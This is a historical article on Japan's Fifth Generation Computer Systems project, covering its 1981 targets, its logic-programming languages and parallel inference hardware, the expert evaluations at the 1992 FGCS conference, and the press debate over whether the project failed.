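# The 1992 close of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and how it was judged

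## What the project had promised

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project was a Japanese government research programme that ran from 1982 to March 1993. Its researchers wanted to build computers that draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, with many processors working on one problem at the same time. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded the project, and a new body in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), ran it. The computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi directed ICOT's research centre. When ICOT presented its final results in June 1992, observers disagreed sharply about whether the project had failed, partly because the planners had promised two different things in 1981. They had described machines that would translate, listen and converse, but they had also set the much more modest goal of a prototype with a certain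 number of processors and a certain speed.

Computer generations were counted by their components, with vacuum tubes making the first, transistors the second, integrated circuits the third and very large-scale chips the fourth. The fifth was to differ in its basic design. In conventional computers, a processor carries out one instruction after another, a scheme that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. MITI wanted to know what might replace it. It assigned the question to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit centre backed by government and industry, which set up a committee in 1979. Kahaner (1993) reports in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* that Koichi Furukawa, one of the planners, later recalled well over a hundred meetings.

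The committee's reasons were partly about national standing. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) argued that Japan no longer needed to chase the more developed countries and should start setting its own research goals. The planners also hoped the new machines would raise productivity in farming, offices and public services, save energy, and help Japan cope with an ageing population.

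### Computing by inference

In most programming languages the programmer spells out the steps that the computer must take. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Prolog is the best-known language of this kind. A rule and a query in Prolog look like this:

```
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
?- grandparent(taro, Who).
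```

The first line is the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The second line is a query for anyone whose grandparent is Taro. Suppose the program also contains the facts that Taro is a parent of Hanako and Hanako is a parent of Ken. The computer uses the rule to split the query into two smaller questions, answers them in turn from the two facts, and prints Ken's name.

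Each of those three matches counts roughly as one logical inference. JIPDEC defined an inference as a single syllogistic step and measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. It estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 machine instructions for each inference, and that the machines of the day ran at about 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

Many processors might share this work. If Taro has four children, four processors can search for his grandchildren at the same time, each looking for the children of one of the four. But some steps depend on earlier ones. A processor that starts with Taro cannot look up Hanako's children until it has found that Hanako is Taro's child, so the processors have to pass results to each other and are sometimes idle.

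Prolog gave the researchers no good way to manage this, and Furukawa, in the summary that Kahaner relayed, called its lack of concurrency a serious problem. Kazunori Ueda responded with a new language, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). Where several rules might apply, a GHC program commits to one and drops the rest, whereas Prolog can go back and try the others. This makes parallel execution much simpler, but programmers lose Prolog's automatic search through alternatives and have to write it themselves. Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the most important achievement for the success of the project.

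Several names recur in accounts of the results. KL1 is the parallel programming language that ICOT built on GHC. PSI is the project's workstation for running logic programs one step at a time, and Multi-PSI joins several PSIs into one machine. PIM, the parallel inference machine, is the final hardware and exists in several versions. PIMOS, the operating system of the parallel machines, is written entirely in KL1.

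### The vision of October 1981

The planners presented their ideas to an international audience at a conference in Tokyo on 19–22 October 1981. JIPDEC (1982) later published the conference programme with a summary of the committee's findings. In its expansive account, the intelligence of the new systems would improve to "approach that of a human being", and people would communicate with them through speech, pictures and everyday language. The machines would learn, make associations, draw inferences and clarify vague requests on their own.

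Behind this the committee had put numbers. Its preliminary report divided the research into 26 themes, and for the basic applications it set final targets along with interim ones for the middle of the project:

| Application | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 5,000 words | 100,000 words, several languages, 90% accuracy, at 30% or less of the cost of human translation |
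| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 inference rules, in limited fields | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in various professional fields |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Simple sentences, several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Identifying speakers | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Storing and finding pictures | About 10,000 items | About 100,000 items, each found in a tenth of a second on average |
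| Playing Go | Amateur "subgrade 10" | Amateur grade 1 |

The broad vision appeared in the committee's printed report as well as in conference speeches and the press. A critic in 1992 who asked whether the Japanese had built a translating machine was therefore holding them to their own committee's target. Some of the figures are less precise than they look, though. The target for translation was 90%, with human editors handling the other 10%, but the unit is not given, and a system that gets nine words in ten right is much less accurate than one that gets nine sentences in ten right. The report was also preliminary, written while the committee was still advising on what a project might contain.

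ICOT's director, Fuchi, later described the commitment more modestly. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) told a conference of translation researchers that the project was proposing basic technologies for future systems, including machine translation. On that description, ICOT was responsible for the technology underlying a translation system, and others might build the system itself.

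### A thousand processors in ten years

The second yardstick is much narrower. As Furukawa summarised the committee's proposals, the goal was to develop a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype of about 1,000 processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. The planners estimated ten years for this, in three stages: three years on basic technologies, four on small and medium subsystems, and three on the complete prototype. (MITI later added an eleventh year.)

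Furukawa was writing in 1993, when the narrower goal had become more comfortable to remember. But JIPDEC had already given the same speed range, 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, in its 1981 report, with 1990 as the target year for prototypes.

Dividing the total by 1,000 processors gives 100,000 to 1 million LIPS each. At the bottom of the range, each processor had to match the fastest machines of 1981, by JIPDEC's own estimate, and at the top it had to be ten times as fast. This assumes that no processor ever waits for another. If the processors spent half their time waiting or exchanging messages, each would need to run at 200,000 to 2 million LIPS to reach the same totals. According to Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, ICOT planned to have its first sequential machine working in December 1983 at 30,000 LIPS, well below even the lowest of these figures.

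The planners left themselves room to change course. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, they would make detailed plans for each stage only at the end of the one before, and the research budget would depend on what the researchers had achieved by then.

The same machine could meet one of these standards and fail the other. A computer with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million LIPS would meet the prototype target even if nobody ever used it to translate a sentence. A good translation program on an ordinary computer would have delivered a large part of the 1981 vision without advancing the prototype. The planners were betting that fast parallel inference was what translation and conversation needed. Reaching the LIPS target would not test this, because LIPS measures how quickly a machine draws conclusions, not whether anyone has supplied the knowledge that would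 make them useful.

### Money and people

MITI covered the whole research budget. Furukawa's figures, as Kahaner gives them, are about 8 billion yen for the first stage (fiscal years 1982 to 1984), 22 billion for the four years of the second, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991, and an estimated 3.6 billion for the extra year, 1992, or about 54 billion yen in total. Creative Computing (1984) reported a similar amount for the first stage, with allocations of 470 million, 2.7 billion and 5.1 billion yen for the three years, a little over 8 billion in all.

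The dollar totals are more confusing, because the yen nearly doubled in value against the dollar during the project. Creative Computing converted the 5.1 billion yen for 1984 into just over $22 million, at about 230 yen to the dollar. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) put the whole cost at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million, at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1984 rate, that would have been only about $235 million. The round figure of $400 million corresponds to a rate of about 135. Converting each year's money at roughly that year's rate gives a total near $350 million, hence the figure of "over $300 million". None of these differences reflects a dispute about how much MITI spent.

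*The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984) reported that the Japanese government had announced about $450 million over the decade and expected companies to match or even double this. At 230 yen to the dollar, $450 million is a little over 100 billion yen, about twice what the government eventually spent in yen. According to *Creative Computing*, the companies had contributed no money by 1984, though they were providing about 100 people part-time.

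The companies did supply researchers. ICOT opened on 14 April 1982, and when Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August, they found forty people in one room of a Tokyo office block. The researchers were on three-year loans from eight firms (Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi, Matsushita, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba) and two national laboratories. Fuchi had picked most of them personally and insisted that everyone except himself be under thirty-five, on the grounds that older people do not make revolutions. The staff later grew, and Ishikawa puts the number of young engineers at around 100. The loans gave the companies staff trained in parallel machines and logic programming, but they also meant that ICOT kept losing experienced people.

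### Alarm in the West

Edward Feigenbaum was a leading American builder of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems in fields such as medicine and chemistry. He and the science writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a threat to American dominance in computing and, eventually, in everything that depends on it. They complained that the United States had no comparable plan. Gaines described the announcement as a shock to "a drowsy West", partly because the Japanese had suddenly given artificial intelligence a standing it did not yet have in the West.

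Some of the alarm came from confusion with a separate project that MITI was also funding, to build a supercomputer for numerical calculation with a target of 10 billion arithmetic operations a second. As Gaines noted, much of the press treated the two projects as one, so some readers mistook the FGCS project for a direct attack on the American supercomputer industry.

Governments and companies responded with programmes of their own. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalled that the official delegations at the 1981 conference concluded that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research and that the project might make it the world leader in computer products. The European Commission then set up ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities in different countries to do research together, and Britain set up a similar programme,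 Alvey. American computer and electronics firms pooled some of their research in a joint company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Treleaven had worked briefly at ICOT and was arguing in June 1992 that the project had succeeded, so his account of its influence is sympathetic. Even he granted that some of the original estimates for speech processing had been too ambitious.

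Not everyone in the West had believed those estimates. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books expected the Japanese to build remarkable hardware but thought the prospects of full success "very dim" if words like "judgment" and "understanding" were to keep their usual meanings. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, made nearly the same distinction when he reviewed Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. In *fifth generation*, McCarthy (1984) wrote that building parallel machines for logic programming was a straightforward engineering task and that there was little doubt it would succeed. He was much less hopeful about the intelligent use of knowledge, which needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. McCarthy's own field was giving programs common sense, and when he asked on a visit to ICOT who was working on it, he was told that no one was.

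## What the final conference showed, and how invited experts judged it

ICOT presented its final results to almost 2,000 people at FGCS'92, an international conference in Tokyo on 1–5 June 1992. David Kahaner covered it for the US Office of Naval Research in the office's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1992), edited by Yamamoto and Barron, and thought it one of the best-planned international meetings he had been to. He reported that most Western visitors were more impressed than they had expected to be. The *FGCS'92 Conference Report* (1992) shows that the invited lectures tended to be about logic. J. A. Robinson, who had devised the inference method behind Prolog, spoke on the history of logic in computing, and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare gave a talk called "Programs are Predicates".

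### The demonstrations

Visitors could try the software in ten booths, with short lectures and videos alongside. ICOT's booklet, *International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems 1992 Demonstrations* (1992), covers the parallel machines with their basic software and twenty other systems. Seven of these helped engineers design electronic circuits. Others diagnosed faults, analysed proteins or processed Japanese text. In 1981 the planning committee had set targets for translation, dictation and Go, but no title in the booklet mentions any of them.

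The theorem prover, MGTP, illustrates what parallel inference meant in practice. Suppose Ken took either the bus or the train, everyone on the bus arrived late, and everyone on the train did too. To prove that Ken arrived late, MGTP assumes he did not and looks for a contradiction. It splits the problem into two cases, one for the bus and one for the train. Both cases contradict the assumption, so Ken must have arrived late. A real problem may split into thousands of cases, which different processors can work on with little communication between them.

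Fuchi told the conference that this prover also served as an inference engine in the legal reasoning system HELIC-II. Statutes are fairly easy to write as rules, but they use terms such as "negligence" without settling which facts count as negligent. HELIC-II therefore combined rules from statutes with a store of past cases. It searched for precedents that resembled the new case, reused their reasoning about the disputed terms, and then applied the statutes. Because precedents might support different conclusions, the system could work out competing arguments in parallel.

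The protein program lined up related proteins to find the parts they share. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. MKTAY and MKAY, for example, match well if the second has a gap after the K. Aligning two strings is easy, but the number of possible arrangements grows enormously with every string added. An iterative aligner like ICOT's starts with a rough arrangement, divides the strings into two groups, realigns one group against the other and keeps the result if it scores better. Many processors can try different divisions at once.

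Nobody knows in advance how long one branch of a proof will take, so it was hard to give each processor an equal share of the work. This was easy in scientific computing, where parallel machines mostly repeated the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers.

### The hardware against its target

The written goal was a prototype with about 1,000 processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. ICOT developed the PIM in five versions, to compare ways of connecting the processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* gives the largest size of each:

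| Version | Maximum processors | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of eight, with a shared memory in each cluster |
| PIM/m | 256 | Single processors in a grid, each with its own memory |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of eight, with a shared memory in each cluster |
| PIM/k | 16 | Four groups of four around one shared memory |
| PIM/i | 16 | Two clusters of eight |

The largest version thus had about half the processors the planners had proposed. The five machines had 1,056 processors in total, but they were separate and used different processors.

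Accounts of the machines' speed differ. David Warren, who led a logic programming group at the University of Bristol, credited ICOT in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* with a machine that exceeded 100 megalips (million logical inferences per second). Prolog had reached at most 40,000 LIPS when Japan announced the project, so this was a gain of 2,500 times. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, also wrote that the project had met its target of 100 megalips. Kahaner was more cautious, writing that the newest machine appeared to be "on the verge" of 100 million inferences a second and that it remained to be seen whether a real application could reach or sustain that speed.

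ICOT's own figure was higher. *Parallel Inference System*, a text for visitors to the demonstrations, put one processor of PIM/p or PIM/m at 300,000 to 600,000 reductions per second. A reduction is one application of a KL1 rule, the nearest thing in KL1 to an inference. From this ICOT concluded that a full PIM/p would achieve about 250 million reductions per second. That is 512 processors at roughly 490,000 each, a total that holds only if no processor ever waits for another. The same calculation for a full PIM/m gives between 77 and 154 million.

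The test program, "append", was also an easy one. It joins two lists by moving along the first, one element at a time. ICOT equated 250 million reductions with 3.6 billion machine instructions, or about 14 instructions each, whereas JIPDEC had estimated 100 to 1,000 per inference on ordinary computers. Some of that difference presumably came from the special hardware and some from the simplicity of append. ICOT described all five versions as still under development, and neither Warren nor Bibel says how anyone had timed a whole machine. The safest description for June 1992 therefore seems to be Kahaner's, that the machines were close to the bottom of the target range, at least on simple programs.

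Warren added that KL1 inferences are "not quite as powerful" as Prolog ones. Prolog records its choices so that it can go back on them. KL1 never goes back, so it needs no such record and does less work at each step. To list all of Taro's grandchildren, Prolog goes back through his children automatically, while a KL1 programmer has to write extra rules to go through the children and collect the answers. The steps these rules add count towards the machine's speed. Sten-Åke Tärnlund had the same reservation about the 100 megalips figure, writing in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS".

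Even if a KL1 inference were worth only half a Prolog one, though, the gain would still be 1,250 times. Most of the gain came from the number of processors. If a PIM/m with 256 processors ran at 100 megalips, each processor would run at about 390,000 LIPS, only ten times the old Prolog figure.

### The workshop of 3 June

On the third day of the conference, ICOT gathered 21 overseas scientists and a larger group of Japanese officials, researchers and company managers to discuss the project. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the purpose was to collect opinions for the final evaluation report and to discuss what ICOT should do after March 1993. Fuchi chaired the workshop himself, and ICOT kept it closed so that people could speak freely. ICOT also meant to thank the guests for ten years of cooperation, which was awkward to combine with an evaluation.

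Ten guests had ten minutes each, plus five for questions:

- David Warren, University of Bristol
- Wolfgang Bibel, Technical University Darmstadt
- Keith Clark, Imperial College London
- Richard Feldmann, US National Institutes of Health
- Gilles Kahn, INRIA, the French national institute for computing research
- Michael McRobbie, Australian National University
- Ehud Shapiro, Weizmann Institute, Israel
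- Rick Stevens, Argonne National Laboratory, United States
- Siwert Sundström, Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS)
- Sten-Åke Tärnlund, Uppsala University

Other participants submitted written reports, and so did Treleaven, who is not on the guest list.

There are good reasons to discount the praise. Uchida and Fuchi, in their *Preface* to the proceedings, say they asked for presentations from foreign researchers who had collaborated with the project. Several disclosed a personal stake. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, recalled helping to invent the family of languages that includes GHC, and credited his professorship to the respect the project had brought to the field. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased.

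Shapiro (1992) was the most candid. The workshop looked to him like "psychological warfare" against the MITI officials present, with members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and urge the officials to extend ICOT's life. Shapiro belonged to this group, having designed Concurrent Prolog, a forerunner of GHC, and he also praised the project and asked for continued support. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, and he allowed that such uniform opinions might be sensible. Kahn had called the logic programming community "weird" in his talk, and he later explained in *FGCS Assessment* that some of its members, though not usually the leaders, behaved as if nothing else deserved attention.

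So the overall verdicts are weak evidence of success. The criticisms deserve more weight, because they came largely from people who wanted the project to look good and the work to continue. Warren is an exception, since his group was developing a competing approach and some of his objections favour it.

### Credit for GHC and PIMOS

The reviewers mainly praised two pieces of software, the language GHC and the operating system PIMOS. Warren considered GHC the most elegant of the languages that commit to one rule, and his own group had drawn on it.

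PIMOS mattered because many computer scientists doubted that anyone could write an operating system in a logic language. An operating system has to keep track of things that change, such as which programs are running and which files are open, while a logical fact stays the same. Languages like KL1 handle change with processes that repeatedly call themselves. A process that manages a file, for example, receives a message, works out the new state of the file, and passes that state to its next call. No variable in the program ever changes its value, but the sequence of calls behaves like an object whose state changes. Bibel put PIMOS at about 133,000 lines of KL1 and thought it had disproved the doubts. Warren compared building PIM and PIMOS to climbing Everest, which shows what is possible but may bring no immediate economic benefit.

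Bibel went much further, arguing that the project had proved that logic improves software production "by orders of magnitude". He based this on the amount of parallel software that ICOT had written in about two and a half years. But nobody had given the same tasks to a second team using a conventional language, and ICOT's programmers were specialists with the designers of KL1 nearby. Clark, who believed that KL1 did make programming quicker, told ICOT that outsiders would have to repeat the experiment before the world accepted it. That would have been hard in 1992, when Kahn could not find a single report that defined the language. Kahn also doubted that logic deserved the credit for PIMOS, whose ideas seemed to him very general and unconnected to logic programming.

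### What the reviewers would have done differently

The most frequent criticism was of the special hardware. Evan Tick (1992) observed in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers regarded the lack of commercially competitive machines as the project's main failure. The project had produced about 500 PSI workstations. By 1992, according to Clark, good Prolog compilers gave comparable speed on ordinary workstations that cost $5,000 and also ran all the usual software. These workstations used chips with simple, fast instructions, and mass-market sales paid for the chips' improvement. Clark bluntly asked about the PIM, "Did you really need to build five?" Warren expected the PIM to lose its advantage to commercial hardware too, and thought that commercial parallel machines could come close to its performance if they ran ICOT's software.

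Bibel conceded that general-purpose chips might improve so quickly that a specialised machine would be outdated by the time it was ready, but he was convinced that specialised machines would win eventually. Tärnlund thought that ICOT could have justified either course, given Japan's strength in hardware. The argument lacked a direct comparison. Two and a half years later, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, compared KL1 on the PIM with a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations.

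Warren's most important objection was that ICOT had left parallelism to the programmer. A logic program does not specify the order in which the computer must answer its questions, so in principle the system could find the parts that can run at the same time, but KL1 programmers had to design a parallel algorithm themselves. Some versions of the PIM shared out work automatically within a cluster, but someone still had to divide it between clusters. Hervé Gallaire, who had directed ECRC, a European research centre with similar interests, warned in *Report on FGCS Project* that large applications might suffer unless ICOT automated that division too.

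Warren argued that explicit parallel programming is so laborious that it is worthwhile only for problems with very heavy computation. But the first step with those problems is to make the sequential program as fast as possible, probably in a low-level language, which is a reason to avoid logic programming altogether. Logic programming is more attractive where the programmer's time costs more than the computer's, and there the programmer wants the system to find the parallelism. If Warren was right, ICOT had combined a convenient kind of language with a kind of parallelism that was laborious to program. Clark replied that ICOT had had little choice, because when it settled on its language, no other logic language that seemed likely to run efficiently on many processors could express the communicating processes that an operating system needs.

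A related complaint was that KL1 has no built-in search. Kahn explained that search and parallelism are hard to combine because a parallel system hands out work to distant processors, while a system that searches may discover at any moment that some of this work is useless and has to be cancelled. ICOT had favoured parallelism, and Warren found the resulting language too low-level for most users yet too high-level to be an efficient foundation for other languages.

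Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström wrote in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that ICOT had tried to translate Prolog-style programs into KL1, with only partial success. Much of the project's early work on natural language relied on Prolog, so ICOT could not make good use of it after the change of language. As a remedy, Warren proposed his group's system, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's search with the essential features of GHC. Clark was inclined to agree that such a language would be a better starting point in 1992, though only with hindsight. Gallaire thought it was too early to say, since Andorra had not yet been proven on truly large problems.

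Several reviewers blamed such problems on the ten-year plan. Warren thought that its fixed duration, milestones and promised machines had made it hard to change direction. Haridi and Sundström judged that ICOT had spent most of its last four years building prototypes of technology it had envisioned by the middle of the project. They recommended funding research in stages, with new goals after each stage. ICOT's planners had intended something similar, with detailed plans made one stage at a time, but the overall goal stayed the same even after the computer industry began to turn away from dedicated hardware around 1985. Bibel saw this persistence as one of the project's great virtues. It also helps to explain how ICOT delivered nearly everything it promised on time, which Haridi and Sundström praised.

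### Practical, but not shown to be better

Shapiro wrote that supporters of logic programming had expected the applications to put its superiority beyond doubt after ten years, with commercial uses well on the way. The demonstrations showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better. He attributed this partly to a lack of time, but more to the artificial setting, in which ICOT had developed applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

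Alain Michard of INRIA, who was outside the field and had never dealt directly with ICOT before, reached much the same conclusion in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992). He admired the machine, GHC and PIMOS, but suspected that other researchers had built similar applications on more traditional computers, and could not see what ICOT's system had added.

The speed-ups on display could not settle this. Bibel reported that some programs came close to a linear speed-up, meaning that 100 processors ran them nearly 100 times as fast as one. But that only compares the PIM with a smaller PIM. A KL1 program that took 1,000 seconds on one processor and 10 seconds on 100 would have a perfect speed-up, but a well-written conventional program that took 8 seconds on a single workstation would still be the better choice. Warren therefore asked ICOT to compare its applications with the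 best alternatives programmers could produce with similar effort.

How much the experts held this against the project depended on the standard they used. Bibel wrote that an economist would have to call the project a "total failure" for the time being, since its economic impact was probably close to zero. But he thought economic impact was the wrong test for basic research, and he called the project an outstanding success. Warren compared ICOT with similar institutes (MCC in the United States, ECRC and SICS) and found its results on a par with theirs. Tick and Treleaven gave more weight to people and institutions. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, pointed to the engineers who had earned doctorates there and made contacts outside their own companies, which was unusual in Japan at the time. Treleaven credited the project with pushing Japanese companies to take software seriously. Gallaire had never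 believed in the grand plan, but he had expected to see "actual use" of some of the technology by 1992, and was disappointed that even the manufacturers who had supplied ICOT's staff did not seem to be using it.

Kahn suggested a reason that had little to do with ICOT's decisions. Artificial intelligence had grown more slowly as a business than investors had hoped, and he thought the main obstacle was the limited number of new problems people could describe well enough for a computer to work on, rather than hardware or software. Faster inference would not increase that number.

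## The press verdict of failure and Fuchi's defence

On 5 June 1992, the last day of FGCS'92, The New York Times ran a story from Tokyo headlined "'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation". The reporter, Andrew Pollack, wrote that a bold attempt to seize the lead in computing was "fizzling to a close". Earlier that week, Fuchi had told the conference in his keynote, "Launching the New Era", that he was quite satisfied with the results. Both men accepted that the thinking machines described in 1981 had not been built and that ICOT had no products ready for the market, but they disagreed about whether ICOT had ever promised to deliver either by 1992.

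### What the Times charged

Pollack's story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, begins with the charge that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals. The charge is fair for the 1981 targets in translation and dictation, but much less so for the parallel prototype, which ICOT had come close to delivering.

Pollack also wrote that the project had failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kahaner, who admired much of what he saw at the conference, provides the best evidence for this. He repeatedly asked responsible people in industry about the project's impact, and consistently heard a polite "not much". Their companies had built the hardware and lent ICOT its researchers, so they knew the technology well and had good reason to be courteous. Kahaner acknowledged that it might be too early to tell. He also thought ICOT might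 have done better with a few big applications than with many small prototypes, because big applications force researchers to work on problems that somebody needs solved.

The most serious charge was that ICOT had gone against the direction of the computer industry. Pollack granted that its approach had seemed wise in 1982, but the industry then changed so quickly that Japan's ability to stick to a plan, usually considered a strength, became a liability. He saw the same danger in high-definition television, where Japan was bringing an analogue system to market after two decades of development, just as some engineers expected a shift to digital.

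This charge treats two bets as one, though they turned out differently. The first was that computers would need many processors. Fuchi told the conference that sceptics had dominated ten years earlier but that the trend now seemed to be changing rapidly, and the industry was moving towards ICOT's position. The second bet was on special machines for logic programs, and many of the invited experts agreed with Pollack, rightly, that it had failed. Treleaven argued that the planners had no alternative to logic when they chose it, since neural networks were still a good seven years away. His argument defends the 1982 decision, which Pollack had not criticised, but does not explain why ICOT was still designing special processors at the end of the decade.

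Pollack took the project as evidence that even MITI could misjudge which technologies would matter, a lesson for Americans debating whether their government should help companies compete. The Japanese announcement had helped to prompt a large Defense Department programme on intelligent systems, including tanks that could navigate on their own. Pollack's warning is reasonable, but one project cannot show that ministries predict worse than companies do. That would require a comparison with the technologies that private firms backed in the same years. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, Stevens warned more narrowly that industrial consortia with government support may be unable to "read the market", particularly over the long term, and inferred that such projects should probably be short.

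Pollack did concede that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. The figure of hundreds is safe, since Kahaner counted almost 200 Japanese researchers who had passed through ICOT and about 75 foreigners who had taken part in the project in some way. A total in the thousands would have to include engineers who learned the methods inside the companies. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a later history of the field, also credits the project with nurturing a generation of researchers in subjects that Japan had not covered well. Kahaner thought that Japanese companies probably had at least as much expertise in parallel and symbolic computing as any of their Western counterparts, so the companies that reported little impact had still gained a good deal of expertise among their staff.

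### Other verdicts

Few other press verdicts from 1992 and 1993 are easy to find, especially from Japanese newspapers. Those newspapers presumably published some, since Fuchi mentioned criticism from inside Japan.

Tech Monitor was harsher than the Times. In an undated item, it reported that MITI had wound up the project, "admitting that the effort had failed" to produce computers that reason as people do. It said most of the participating companies had built only one-off prototypes and had not put them into production. It also cited the Washington Post as saying that the software would be of little value unless someone paid to convert it for commercial machines. The point about conversion was sound, but the item gets other facts wrong. It calls ICOT the "Institute for Computers Of Tomorrow" and says it was closing that week, although it stayed open until 1995.

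The supposed admission is also hard to reconcile with what officials wrote under their own names. In March 1993 Yuji Yamadori, a director at JIPDEC, wrote from MITI's point of view that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent", according to the text Kahaner relayed. This is faint praise from the organisation that had planned the project, but it does not concede failure.

Reports that the project had lost its way were already appearing several years before it closed in 1992. In October 1989 the Los Angeles Times (1989), judging the project against its original vision, reported that it had veered away from advancing artificial intelligence. Computer experts at Argonne, which had just hosted a conference on the project, were looking at the machine and were impressed. One of the hosts, Ewing Lusk, thought the project was "pretty much on track". The press and the specialists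 differed in the same way in 1992.

A South Korean policy bulletin of 30 June 1992 gave a more balanced account. In *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* ("The merits and faults of fifth-generation computer research"), Hwang (1992) wrote that ICOT had scaled down its plan for a thinking machine with 1,000 chips and had ended with a system of 256 processors. Citing a recent report, Hwang listed four missed goals: the thinking machine itself, programming in natural language, pattern recognition and a standard operating system. But Hwang thought the main gain was in the 184 young scientists and engineers whom companies had sent to ICOT, and who took their experience back to firms that hoped artificial intelligence would make it easier to handle Japanese on computers. Hwang also noted that most MITI projects of this kind aimed to interest companies in a new field, which is much easier than selling a product.

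Outside the press, the project soon became a common example in arguments about government. Griffith (1993), who worked in computing at the University of Chicago, told an online forum in August 1993 that it was "just about the perfect thing to point to" when someone argued for government direction of computer science. This was one person's opinion, based on the rise of object-oriented programming rather than on anything ICOT had built.

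### "Launching the New Era"

Fuchi gave his keynote before Pollack's story appeared, but much of it addressed the same accusation. He said people had formed an exaggerated picture of the project at the start, and some still held it. They thought ICOT was trying to solve some of the hardest problems in artificial intelligence within ten years, or to build a machine that translated as well as a human. He traced this picture to the Tokyo conference of October 1981, where the planners had discussed "many different dreams and concepts" that then became sensational news around the world. He thought no vision on that scale could become a real project in its original form, because nobody could manage it. By the time the work started, the plans were much more modest.

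Machine translation was his main example. According to Fuchi, the planners took it off the list of goals because nobody could complete such an intelligent system in ten years. Some Japanese companies had also begun to develop simpler translation systems and were bound to compete with one another. The planners also cut much of the work on pattern recognition because MITI had already run a ten-year project on it. If Fuchi was right, ICOT had largely decided not to attempt one of the four things Hwang said it had failed at.

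Fuchi's hypothesis was that parallel inference would provide the core technology for computers that went beyond the conventional kind. He had worked on the idea for about four years before drawing it up in 1980. He showed the audience his diagram from the 1981 conference so that they could compare it with the results. He said that research consists of assuming a hypothesis and verifying it, and that unless the hypothesis is pure and clear, nobody can be sure what the work has verified. For this reason ICOT had built its final hardware and software around a single language, KL1, despite some resistance from its own researchers.

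This also explains the small prototypes that disappointed Kahaner. Fuchi stressed that the programs for circuit design, genetics and law were meant to show that parallel inference was effective. They only had to be difficult enough to test the method, so it mattered less whether lawyers or biologists wanted them.

Fuchi thought the project had succeeded, but he qualified the claim. He said the original goal was to create the core of the next generation of computer technology, and that ICOT had created that core, "or at least provided an example". Providing an example is a much smaller achievement than creating the core. It shows that engineers can build a complete system around parallel inference, which Stevens also accepted. Supporting the stronger claim, that future computers ought to work this way, required the kind of comparison Warren had asked for.

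### The keynote and the caption

The Times printed a quotation from Fuchi as a photograph caption. In Watkins's version, Fuchi says that ten years ago the project faced criticism for being too reckless, and that it now faces criticism "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". The keynote contains very similar remarks, but there Fuchi endorses neither criticism. He attributes the old charge of recklessness to a "false impression", and he describes the present critics as "claiming that the project has failed".

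In the caption Fuchi seems to concede the failure, while in the keynote he reports it as other people's opinion and then disputes it. This difference does not show that the Times misquoted him, because the caption may come from an interview or from a different translation of something he said in Japanese. The caption is also fairly close to his position on the facts, since he agreed that nobody had realised the grand goals. But it omits his main point, that these had not been the project's goals, so a reader who saw only the newspaper could easily have concluded that the director agreed with the headline.

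### Whose hopes were they?

Kahaner took Fuchi's side and went further. He wrote that the "impossibly high expectations" were Western, and that the project should be judged only against what the Japanese had claimed. He remembered Western scientists greeting the project with a mixture of derision and panic, which would let them say "we told you so" whatever happened.

There was plenty of Western exaggeration. In August 1984 Creative Computing said that difficult programming languages, incompatible programs and the labour of putting human knowledge into machine form "are to disappear". The writer compared the coming change to the progress from the first hand-built Benz to the Honda Civic.

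Kahaner's claim about the Western writers is only half right, because the Japanese committee had itself published the main promises. Fuchi was more candid about this than Kahaner. He recalled the proverb that a horse designed by a committee turns out to be a camel, and said that his own committee's enthusiasm seemed to have added some extra humps. He had been saying so in public for ten years, "at least in Japanese". Many foreigners would therefore have missed his reservations, though they could read the committee's report in English.

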